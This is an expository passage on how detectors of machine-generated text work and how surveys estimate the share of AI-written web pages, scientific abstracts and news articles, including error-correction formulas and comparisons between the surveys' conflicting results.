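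The detectors disagree partly because they measure different things. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters machine-written. Open Pangram and Pangram 4 flagged at least a quarter of the texts that were less than a quarter machine-written. Those latter flags are correct if "machine-generated" means that a model contributed anything to the text, but false positives if it means that a model wrote most of it.

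Counting tokens doesn't always work either. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has a clear author. But if a model rephrases a person's whole paragraph, the words are the model's and the ideas are the person's. Thai and colleagues designed EditLens for this second kind of text. They treated a revision with a cosine distance below 0.03 as still human-written, which exempts a corrected typo or an added comma.

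A single score can also hide quite different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) splits the score into scope, which is how much of the text a model edited, and intensity, which is how heavily it edited those parts, then multiplies the two to get an overall score. An article scores 0.1 whether a model lightly edits half of it, at an intensity of 0.2, or completely rewrites a tenth of it. The overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two tests, so the main gain is showing where the editing happened.

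The EditLens score also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. When people revised machine-generated drafts, the drafts' EditLens scores fell by 0.33 on average. A model's draft revised by a person could therefore get the same middling score as a person's draft revised by a model. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *Beyond the Final Actor*, try to separate these cases with four classes that record both who created a text and who edited it.

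A researcher conducting a survey has to choose a definition of machine-generated text before choosing a threshold. A report that 40% of pages are "AI" could mean that models wrote them, or that many of their authors asked a chatbot to tidy up the prose. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* warns against misreading a detector's "40% AI" for a single page as proof that a model wrote 40% of its words.

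### Combining evidence from a whole website

A detector has more to work with if the question is whether a language model wrote most of a *website*. DeGenTWeb, which He and Govindan's team first published in May 2026, classifies sites in this way:

1. It extracts the main text of each page and keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens.
2. It drops pages that are mostly lists or repetition, and pages that mostly duplicate others on the same site.
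3. It runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages.
4. It summarises the 15 scores by their 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th percentiles.
5. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, uses these nine numbers to label the site.

DeGenTWeb's classifier was trained and tested on 10,000 human-written sites archived in 2014 and 1,172 altered sites, in which the main text of every page had been replaced by language models. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed 1.5% of the altered ones. With only one page per site, those rates would have been 0.70% and 15.2%. The classifier also missed 2% to 3% of sites from two commercial AI site builders, Wix and B12.

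The low false-positive rate matters because most sites are still human-written. If 5% of sites were machine-generated and a detector caught them all but had a 1% false-positive rate, one in six of the sites it flagged would be human-written. At a 0.12% false-positive rate, one in 45 would be.

DeGenTWeb is designed to ignore light use of AI. It flagged at most three of 328 sites whose human-written text a model had only polished, so its results aren't comparable with those of a detector that counts AI-edited pages. It also needs a lot of prose. Only about 21% of the recent pages the team collected passed its filters, and it doesn't classify sites with fewer than 15 passing pages.

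Pooling pages helps when the errors on different pages are unrelated, because they tend to cancel out, but not when every page has the same problem. For example, DeGenTWeb flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because Binoculars classifies memorised text as machine-generated and the whole site consists of it.

New models cause the same problem on a much larger scale. Wix overhauled its site builder in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb missed all 67 sites the team then built with it. The median page on these sites scored 0.97 on Binoculars, close to the human average, compared with 0.86 for the earlier Wix sites. The team also made sites with nine models from 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site from five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.

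This may also explain why Binoculars performs badly on live pages. Visokay and colleagues found that it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent English pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it caught 34% to 73% of machine-involved text on benchmarks. Some of Open Pangram's flags are false, but probably too few to explain the gap.

He and Govindan got much better results with Pangram's commercial detector. It correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

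### Detecting the structure of company blog posts

In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) looks at how a text is organised rather than which words it uses. Madler, who works at the company Sitefire, collected 2,250 posts from the blogs of 268 companies, all archived before ChatGPT was released. A language model wrote a brief for each post, and five other models each wrote a new post from the brief.

Another language model then answered 203 multiple-choice questions about every post, including 176 about structure. Examples include whether the post states its thesis before the first section, whether it contrasts a modern method with an outdated one, and whether the ending restates the thesis. Machine-generated posts did all three more often. A classifier trained on the answers about structure reached a macro-F1 of 97.0 out of 100 on posts from companies it had not seen in training.

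The classifier would be less accurate in practice than it sounds. The test set had 1,450 machine-generated posts and 290 human ones. Of the classifier's 29 mistakes, nine were machine-generated posts it missed and 20 were human posts it wrongly flagged, a false-positive rate of 6.9%. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 posts of which 100 were machine-generated, it would flag about 99 of the machine-generated posts and 62 of the human ones, so nearly four in ten flags would be wrong.

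The best word-based classifiers made no mistakes on the same posts. The argument for using structure is that it should survive rewording, and when each model reworded its own posts, macro-F1 fell only to 96.1. But the score of a classifier that used only the 27 questions about style also fell only slightly, from 88.1 to 87.1. The test therefore doesn't show that structure survives rewording better than style does, though a heavier rewrite might reveal a difference.

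Despite its name, SlopShape measures machine origin, not quality. A post that announces its argument and summarizes it at the end may be dull, but a reader in a hurry could find it easier to use than the human original.

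## Estimating the machine-generated share of a corpus

Researchers can use a detector with known error rates to estimate how much of a corpus is machine-generated. They must first decide what to count, and that decision alone can change the estimate severalfold.

### Deciding what to count

Nobody has a list of every web page, so a survey needs a substitute. Visokay and colleagues used Common Crawl because it publishes an index of the pages in each crawl, from which they could draw a random sample. The index leaves out pages behind logins, content inside apps and sites that block crawlers, so their results don't cover most social media.

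The estimated share also depends on whether one counts sites, pages or words. Suppose nine websites each have 100 human-written pages of 500 words, and a tenth has 600 machine-generated pages of 1,000 words. Machine-generated text then makes up 10% of the sites, 40% of the pages and 57% of the words. Someone assembling a pretraining corpus should probably count words or tokens, because the cost of training depends on them.

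Surveys of new pages and surveys of all pages also measure different things. Suppose a collection of 1,000 pages includes 100 machine-generated ones, and that 200 more pages arrive each year, half of them machine-generated. The share among new pages stays at 50%, while the share of the whole collection rises from 10% to 17% after one year and 21% after two.

Finally, many pages contain hardly any text, and detectors are unreliable on short passages. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, after removing menus and similar material. About 58% of the pages in the crawls qualified. They estimate that Open Pangram would have flagged only 13% to 19% of English-language pages in August 2026 if they had counted every such page without extracting the main text. Their corrected estimate for English-only pages with enough text is about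 33%.

### Correcting for detector errors

A detector flags some pages correctly and others by mistake, so

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

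Suppose Open Pangram flags 30% of a set of English-only pages. Its sensitivity was 0.725 on the benchmarks it hadn't trained on, and its false-positive rate on old English-only pages was 4.5%. The true machine-generated share is then (0.30 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 37.5%. In a set of 1,000 pages, the detector would catch 272 of the 375 machine-generated ones and wrongly flag 28 of the others, for a total of 300 flags.

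If the pages were bilingual, the false-positive rate would be 28.5%, and the same calculation would give a machine-generated share of (0.30 − 0.285) / (0.725 − 0.285), or about 3.4%. The detector would still flag 300 pages in 1,000, but about 275 of them would be false positives.

The formula gives a negative share if the detector flags a smaller fraction of pages than its false-positive rate, and a share above 100% if it flags a larger fraction than its sensitivity. Either result means that the sample is too small or that the error rates don't fit the corpus. Wrong error rates can also produce a plausible share, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

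The estimate is also unstable when the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate or when most flags are false. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point lowers the estimate from 37.5% to 36.6% in the English example, but from 3.4% to 1.2% in the bilingual example. If the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the flags contain no information about origin and the formula divides by zero.

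A single correction can also fail when a corpus mixes different kinds of pages. If half the pages are English-only and half are bilingual, the detector might flag 30% of each. Correcting each half separately then gives an overall machine-generated share of 20.5%, while averaging the two false-positive rates and applying the formula once gives 24.1%.

### Sampling five million pages

Visokay and colleagues' survey covers all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, which scores a domain by the links pointing to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring domains. A domain's score is roughly the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there.

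They divided each ranking into six tiers and aimed to draw 20,000 domains per crawl, then took a random sample of pages from each domain. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, so they included every domain in it. The lowest tier has 90% of the domains, mostly those of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The whole sample has 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains.

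The researchers oversample the top tier because it holds only 2.7% of the eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl, and a simple random sample would include too few of them to compare the tiers. The raw sample doesn't resemble the crawl, so they have to reweight the results, which makes the analysis harder.

### Letting the error rates vary

Visokay and colleagues estimated the error rates and the machine-generated share together in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it with data. It works roughly like this:

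1. Pages go into groups by language, length, PageRank tier and type of domain, such as .com or .edu. The sample contains 394 combinations.
2. Each group has its own machine-generated share in each crawl. The model builds this share from an effect for each of the four characteristics and a trend over time. A group with few pages therefore borrows information from similar groups.
3. The false-positive rate also varies between groups and comes mainly from crawls before 2022. Sensitivity comes from benchmarks, with one value per detector for English and another for non-English text.
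4. After 2021, each detector's error rates can shift once, because both human and machine-generated text may have changed since then.
5. The estimates for the groups are averaged, with each group weighted by its number of eligible pages in the crawl.

The following table illustrates the last step with the August 2026 estimates for four language groups. "AI share" includes both machine-generated and AI-edited pages.

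| Language of page | Share of eligible pages | AI share | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 11.8 points |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 6.3 points |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 5.1 points |
| Unknown | 1.7% | 27.8% | 0.5 points |

The contributions add up to the overall estimate of 23.6%, apart from rounding.

### What the survey found

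About 24% of eligible pages in August 2026 were machine-generated or AI-edited. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true share was between 22.9% and 24.4% (the 95% credible interval). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Subtracting this growth from the August 2026 share gives about 11% in January 2025 and 2% in February 2023.

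The share varied widely by type of domain. It was 29.5% on .com, 20.4% on .net, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Some of the gap exists because .com pages are more often in English. The model estimates that if every type of domain had the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers, the share would be 26.4% on .com, 7.0% on .edu and 7.5% on .gov. The .edu and .gov estimates are less certain because most combinations of language, length and tier in that mix don't occur on those domains, so the model had to extrapolate.

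The share was 11.6% in the best-linked tier and 27.5% in the least-linked one, and adjusting for language, length and type of domain barely changed this. The two lowest tiers account for about 79% of the growth since December 2021, a figure Visokay and colleagues emphasize, but they also hold about 71% of the pages, so they contributed only a little more than their size would suggest.

Someone clicking links at random would see a smaller share of AI text than 24%, because they would spend far more time on the best-linked domains than their number of pages suggests, and those domains have less of it. A corpus builder who counts words instead of pages would probably find a larger share, because 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words were machine-generated or AI-edited, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150 words. Some of that gap may come from the model's assumption that detectors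 are equally sensitive to short and long texts.

### How the estimate could be wrong

The table lists the assumptions that matter most and a likely way for each to fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from before 2022 contain almost no machine-generated text | Some of the flags on them were correct | Estimate too low |
| The two detectors miss machine-generated pages independently | They tend to miss the same pages | Estimate probably too low |
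| False-positive rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed the same | Human writing keeps getting more like model output | Estimate too high |
| Sensitivity shifted once after 2021 and then stayed the same | Newer models are harder to detect | Estimate too low |
| Sensitivity is the same for all lengths | Detectors miss more of the short texts | Estimate too low for short pages |
| Pages on one domain are no more alike than other pages in their group | Sites tend to use AI for most of their pages or for none | Interval too narrow |

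The result depends heavily on the assumption that false-positive rates shifted only once, and the credible interval doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong. After 2021, flags can rise because there is more machine-generated text or because the detector wrongly flags more human text, and the flags alone can't distinguish the two causes.

Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in 16 other ways. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that had a time trend and let the error rates shift once. The estimate was 27.7% with no shift, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The pilot data couldn't show which version was right.

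A very large drift seems unlikely, though. By the simple formula, Open Pangram's false-positive rate would have to have risen from 4.5% to about 18% to halve the 32.8% figure for English-only pages. Running the detector on recent pages documented as human-written would test for drift directly.

In the fitted model, the second detector, Binoculars, catches only about 5% of machine-generated pages in the early crawls and about 18% in later ones, far fewer than on benchmarks. The survey therefore relies almost entirely on Open Pangram.

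The non-English figure is even less reliable, because only Open Pangram scored those pages. Its sensitivity on the benchmark was 36%, but the fitted shift raises this to about 55% after 2021. Across versions of the model, the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% for pages with no English and from 32.2% to 33.6% for English-only pages. English-only pages had the higher share in every version, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

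### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate the share without classifying individual documents. If a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 11% of model-written sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new corpus, then the model wrote about 10% of the sentences in that corpus. This is the correction formula again, with the word as a very poor detector that has a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 11%.

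Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, combined many such words to study peer reviews at AI conferences. They took older reviews as examples of human writing and had a language model write reviews from the same instructions. From these they calculated how often each adjective appears in human and machine-generated sentences. The probability of seeing a particular set of adjectives in a sentence is then

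(1 − share) × probability in human text + share × probability in machine-generated text

The program uses maximum likelihood, trying different values of the share and keeping the one that makes the whole corpus most probable. It estimated that models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, and found no significant sign of this in reviews for the Nature journals. The 10.6% could mean that models wrote or substantially modified every sentence in about a tenth of the reviews, or about a tenth of the sentences in every review.

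The method takes very little computation, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes its use on scientific papers. Its weak point is the machine-generated reference text, because nobody knows which models and prompts the real authors used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, which put the share at 35% and 18%.

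The choice of human reference text can also bias the estimate. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) ran the method on abstracts from 2021, when the share should have been close to zero. With a single word list for all countries and fields, the estimate averaged 4.4% across combinations of country and field. It was about 9% for the United States, at most 1% for Russia, and 17% for economics and management. Using a separate list for each combination cut the standard deviation from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points but left the average about the same. Separate lists therefore make comparisons between groups fairer but don't remove the false positives.

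Elazar and Antoniak found a similar problem in computer-science preprints from 2020 to 2022, where the method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models. They treated these figures as false-positive rates and used them to correct the later estimates, which came to 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers in 2025.

### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) uses no machine-generated reference text. It projects each word's 2024 frequency from its 2021 and 2022 frequencies and compares the projection with the actual frequency, much as epidemiologists calculate excess deaths. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed with a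 language model.

Combining words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, so Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The true share could be much higher, because an abstract processed by a model may contain none of these words.

Holzwarth and colleagues tried to turn the minimum into an estimate of the actual share. In their calculation,

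share = (observed frequency − expected human frequency) / (frequency in AI-assisted papers − expected human frequency)

Nobody can observe how often a word appears in AI-assisted papers, but the frequency can't exceed 100%, and assuming 100% gives a minimum for the share of papers that are AI-assisted. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so the minimum share is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. The analysis then uses sets of words so large that almost every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, which makes the 100% assumption close to the truth.

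By this method, 89% of the biomedical papers in the collection showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. The unit of measurement again makes a large difference, because a paper counts if a model helped with any part of it. For random 255-word passages, the figure was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

A drawback of large word sets is that human authors also use these words constantly. In 2022, 93% of papers from the United States already contained at least one word from the set used to compare countries, and by 2025 the figure was 97%. If human usage had stayed at 93%, the formula would give an AI-assisted share of about 57%. Holzwarth and colleagues report 39% because they extended a rising trend, which puts expected human usage at about 95%. A difference of two percentage points in expected human usage therefore changes the estimate by 18 points.

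Their simulation recovered the true share to within two points, but it took the human frequencies as known, so it didn't test this extrapolation. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley provides better support, since over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. The 89% may still be too high if authors have picked up the models' vocabulary, or too low if they now avoid it.

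Word lists also go out of date. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers and found 796 that surged after 2022 and another 71, including "delve", that rose and then fell. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, so an estimate based on it would have shown a sharp fall in scientists' use of language models.

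Word-frequency methods suit scientific papers, which have a fairly stable form and vocabulary. The mix of pages in Common Crawl changes more, and a crawl with more shops or fewer English pages would have different word frequencies even if nobody used AI. The estimates also apply only to the corpus as a whole, so a corpus builder can't use them to decide which pages to remove.

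## Why surveys of the web report anything from a tenth to a half

The corrected estimate of about 33% for English-only pages lies between two other results from 2026. The Pew Research Center put the share at 10% of English-language pages in July, and the marketing agency Graphite put it at about half of new English articles. The results differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. The gap between Pew and Visokay's team is harder to explain, because both ran the same detector on the same archive.

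### What each survey counted

For the Pew survey, Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram and counted every page that scored at least 0.2 out of 1. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages met that threshold. Many pages in that crawl were older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%.

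Each month, Dolezal and colleagues sampled only English pages that the Internet Archive had just saved for the first time, with at most one page per host. They scored only the longest paragraph of each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By the first half of 2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Some of these pages may have been online for years before the Archive found them, which would lower the share.

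Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, covers a narrower group of pages. Graphite drew 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Each had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and hidden markup that identifies the page as an article for search engines. The company ran three detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero) and averaged the shares of articles that each classified as primarily AI-generated. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was 49.9%.

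*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. An earlier Pangram detector labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and machine writing, for a total of 9.1%.

| Survey | Pages in the sample | Detector | A page counts if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues (Pew) | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | It scores at least 0.2 | 10% |
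| Same survey, dated pages | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram | It scores at least 0.2 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age with 500 or more characters of main text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with error correction | A model generated or edited the text | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per host, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | The longest paragraph is AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
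| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Average of three | It is mostly machine-generated | 49.9% |
| Newspaper audit | Articles from American newspapers, summer 2025 | Pangram 2.0 | It is AI-generated or mixed | 9.1% |

### New pages, articles and edited pages

Pew's two figures show that a page's age matters, but they probably exaggerate how much. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code, and Bestvater and colleagues warn that these aren't a random subset of the web. Suppose that 1,250 of the 10,000 pages in July had dates after ChatGPT's release. Then 35% of them, or about 440 pages, would have reached the threshold. The other 560 flagged pages would be among the remaining 8,750, a rate of 6.4%. That remainder mixes old pages with undated new ones in unknown proportions. If blogs and news sites give dates more often than shops do,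 the 35% may describe those sites better than new pages in general.

Pew notes that its 35% is close to the 35% that Dolezal's team found, but the match could be partly luck. Pew's figure covers pages from a period of more than three and a half years that were still online in July 2026, while the team's figure covers pages that were new to the Archive about a year earlier.

Articles are also a special kind of page. In early 2025, Graphite found that 49.6% of new articles were machine-generated, above the 35% of newly archived pages. Graphite required markup that exists mainly to help search engines, so its sample may contain unusually many sites that publish in bulk to attract search traffic. Graphite also counted every sampled article, so a site with 4,000 machine-generated articles could appear many times in its sample but only once in a sample with one page per host. But sampling by host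 gives more weight to small, obscure sites, where Visokay's team found the most machine-generated text. Sampling by host instead of by page could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

The newspaper audit found a machine-generated share of only 9.1% while Graphite was reporting about half for articles in general. Both studies used Pangram, so a difference that large is more likely to come from the publishers than from the detector. The share also varied among newspapers. It was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. By owner, it was over 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and under 1% at Hearst.

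The gap between English and other languages even reverses depending on the sample. In the newspaper sample, the detector flagged 8.0% of English articles and 31.0% of articles in other languages, most of them Spanish. Across the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues found the higher share in English. A survey of one kind of publisher therefore can't represent the web, even in a simple comparison of English with other languages.

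The effect of counting AI-edited text depends on how people in the sample use language models. The effect on Graphite's result is small. Graphite calls its category "primarily AI-generated" but includes everything that GPTZero labels "mixed". GPTZero gave 6.4% of the articles that label, so excluding these from the count would lower the average of the three detectors by only two or three percentage points. Excluding mixed articles from the newspaper audit's count would cut its figure from 9.1% to 5.2%. The effect is largest in a second sample from the audit, 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram labelled 0.85% of these as mixed and only 0.11% as AI-generated, so counting the mixed pieces raises the share almost ninefold.

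Machine translation, which was common before chatbots, raises a similar problem. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues argued that much of the text on the web in many languages is low-quality machine translation. Dolezal and colleagues cite that work among earlier studies that covered only part of the web. Surveys that use Pangram probably miss much of this text. The newspaper researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. The label stayed the same for 83.2% of the translations, and most of the changes were from AI to human. Pangram would therefore usually still label a human-written article as human after machine translation.

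### The same detector on the same archive

Pew reports 10% for English pages and Visokay's team reports 32.8%, although both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors closes little of the gap. Open Pangram had a false-positive rate of about 1% on Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and it caught 72.5% of machine-generated texts on benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's figure from 10% to 12.6%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector caught just 28% of machine-generated pages.

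The correction that Visokay and colleagues apply doesn't explain the gap either. Their published model parameters imply that Open Pangram catches at least 93% of recent machine-generated English pages, far more than it catches on the benchmarks. At that rate, it must have flagged roughly a third of their English-only pages before correction, about three times the share it flagged in the other survey.

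Short pages account for much of this difference. Visokay's team counted only the 58% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text, whereas Pew states no minimum length. If 58% of English-only pages are also that long, and the shorter ones contain no machine-generated text, then 32.8% of the longer pages is 19% of all English-only pages.

Pew may also have counted some pages that contain English and another language. Visokay's team put such pages in a separate group, which had a lower share. The next table shows the effect of including bilingual pages.

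| Group of English pages | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| English-only, 500 or more characters | 32.8% | Published estimate |
| English-only and bilingual, 500 or more characters | 27.6% | Calculated from the published shares of each group |
| English-only and bilingual, any length | 16.0% | Inferred, assuming no machine-generated text on short pages |
| Pew's pages, corrected for detector errors | 12.6% | Calculated, with a sensitivity measured at another threshold |
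| Pew's pages | 10% | Published share of flagged pages |

The assumption that short pages contain no machine-generated text probably makes the remaining gap look too small. The estimated share was 15.2% among pages that only just qualified, with 500 or more characters but fewer than 150 words, and it's unlikely to fall to zero just below the cut-off. Visokay and colleagues write that their range of 13% to 19% for all English pages without text extraction "brackets" Pew's result, but Pew's 10% is below that range, and they don't show how they calculated the range.

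#### Menus and other surrounding text

The two teams also gave the detector different text from each page. Visokay's team used only the main text, whereas Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which keep all the text in the page body, including menus and footers. Suppose a shop page has a 200-word machine-generated product description and 600 words of menus and delivery terms. Pew would run the detector on all 800 words, only a quarter of them from the description.

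Long pages could make this worse. Pangram trained the open model on at most 1,024 tokens per text, or roughly 770 English words. Neither survey states whether it cut longer pages to that length. If Pew did, the detector may have scored mostly menu text on some pages and none of the article.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. In the closest test, Dolezal and colleagues gave detectors the same machine-generated texts with and without a web page's HTML code. Binoculars caught all the plain texts but only 88.6% of those inside HTML, while Pangram v3 gave the same scores to both. The Pangram result counts slightly against the explanation, but Pangram v3 is a different model from Open Pangram, and the test added HTML tags rather than several hundred words of menus.

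#### Different thresholds

Pew used a threshold of 0.2. Visokay's team set its threshold to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts but doesn't report the value. It could be very different from 0.2, because the score that produces that rate varies greatly between collections. *IdeaLens* (2026) calibrated the same open model on 80,000 human-written documents and needed a threshold of 0.828.

Pages from before 2022 contain almost no machine-generated text, so they give some idea of which set-up flags more pages in error. Visokay's team flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period, compared with Pew's 1% or so. Part of the difference comes from their sample, which contains many pages from the best-linked sites, where the false-positive rate was 7.9%. Weighting each tier of sites by its number of pages lowers the overall rate to about 3.2%. If the detector would have flagged none of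 the short pages, the rate for pages of all lengths is about 1.9%, still nearly twice Pew's. A lower threshold would raise the rate, and removing menus might too.

The old pages also suggest that Pew's sample contains few bilingual pages. Visokay's team flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages, so if Pew had sampled many of them, it would probably have flagged far more than 1% of its old pages, unless its threshold or the text it used avoided the problem. With bilingual pages excluded, Pew's corrected 12.6% should be compared with 19% rather than 16%.

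Bestvater and colleagues at Pew also checked their threshold by running 62,370 of their pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector, and got similar overall shares. They had picked the threshold of 0.2 to match Pangram 3.3, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation, but it does mean that the detector would have reported roughly Pew's 10% for the same text. Pangram 3.3 flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives probably don't inflate the 10% much. It could still have missed machine-generated pages, especially if the menus interfered with detection.

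The two detectors disagreed more about individual pages than their 96% agreement suggests. Cohen's kappa was 0.61. If both flagged the same number of pages, each flagged about 5.4% of all pages, and only 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other.

#### Government websites

Page length can't be the whole explanation, as the results for .gov pages show. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 0.76% of these pages, or five out of 669. Visokay's team estimated 5.8% for August. Even if short pages contain no machine-generated text, that estimate would still come to 3.4% of all .gov pages, or about 22 out of 669.

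Some of those 22 expected pages are probably false positives that the model failed to remove. The model estimates that about 1.8% of .gov pages were machine-generated or AI-edited in December 2021, when the true share was almost certainly close to zero. Subtracting that 1.8% leaves about 16 expected pages. Chance alone would still rarely produce a count as low as five, and a few months of growth can't explain the difference.

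Page length therefore explains up to about 14 points of the 23-percentage-point gap between the two surveys. The rest probably comes from differences in the text the detector read, the threshold and the remaining detector errors, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Someone could find out by running Open Pangram on a few thousand pages from one crawl, using both versions of the text at both thresholds.

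### Whether the plateau in new articles conflicts with a rising total

Graphite found that the machine-generated share of articles reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and that it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presents this plateau as a sign that AI content hasn't taken over the web. Visokay's team found that the machine-generated share of all English-only pages rose by 10.8 percentage points a year over roughly the same period, from January 2025 to August 2026.

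Both can be true, because new pages keep replacing older ones that people wrote. If the total number of pages stays the same, then

yearly rise = share of pages replaced each year × (machine-generated share of new pages − machine-generated share of the pages they replace)

The machine-generated share of all English-only pages rose from about 16% to 33% in that period, averaging about 24%. If half of new pages were machine-generated, their share would be 26 points above that average, and replacing 42% of pages a year would produce the observed rise. That's a high rate, but a crawl also changes when the crawler visits different sites, and about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to Common Crawl.

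The acceleration is harder to reconcile with a plateau. If the share among new pages were constant, the total should rise more slowly as it approaches 50%. Visokay and colleagues found that it rose faster instead, as the share among English-only pages had grown by only 6.7 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025. Graphite's share for new articles averaged roughly 35% in that earlier period, and by the same formula crawls would have needed to replace only about a quarter of their pages each year.

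Replacement may have sped up, or machine-generated text may have kept spreading among other new pages, such as product listings, after it had levelled off among articles. Site owners may also have had models rewrite their old pages. Some of the rise could be false positives, if human writing has become more like model output.

Dolezal and colleagues found that 35% of new pages were machine-generated or AI-edited. At that rate, the share among all pages couldn't reach 33% until nearly every older page had disappeared. Either the share among new pages has risen since mid-2025, or differences in sampling and detection make the two figures hard to compare.

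The plateau could be an illusion if detectors miss a growing share of machine-generated articles. Graphite checked for this by testing three detectors on 2,000 articles each from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest miss rate was 4.9%, for Copyleaks on Gemini. The detectors also wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and correcting for both kinds of error barely changes the 49.9%. If the true share had reached 60% by early 2026, the detectors would have to be missing about 18% of machine-generated articles, far more than in the test. But Graphite's test articles came straight from the models, with the same prompts throughout. Articles that publishers edit or disguise would be harder to detect, so the test makes a hidden rise less likely but doesn't rule it out.

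Graphite's explanation is that publishers stopped increasing their output because machine-generated articles do badly in search results. A separate Graphite study found few such articles in Google and ChatGPT, but that doesn't show why publishers behaved as they did.

### Shared detectors and commercial interests

All of these surveys use a detector from Pangram Labs, and the company helped three of the teams. The newspaper audit has co-authors from Pangram. Dolezal and colleagues received a research grant from the company, which they applied for after choosing its detector, and Visokay and colleagues received free credits. Both of these teams state that the company had no influence on the research.

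Similar results from Pangram's detectors are weaker confirmation than they look, though the figures may still be right. If human marketing copy contained a pattern that all of Pangram's models mistook for machine writing, every survey using them would give too high a figure. Pangram's own tests of the open model gave false-positive rates from zero to 5.5%. The highest rate came from five mistakes in a set of only 91 human texts.

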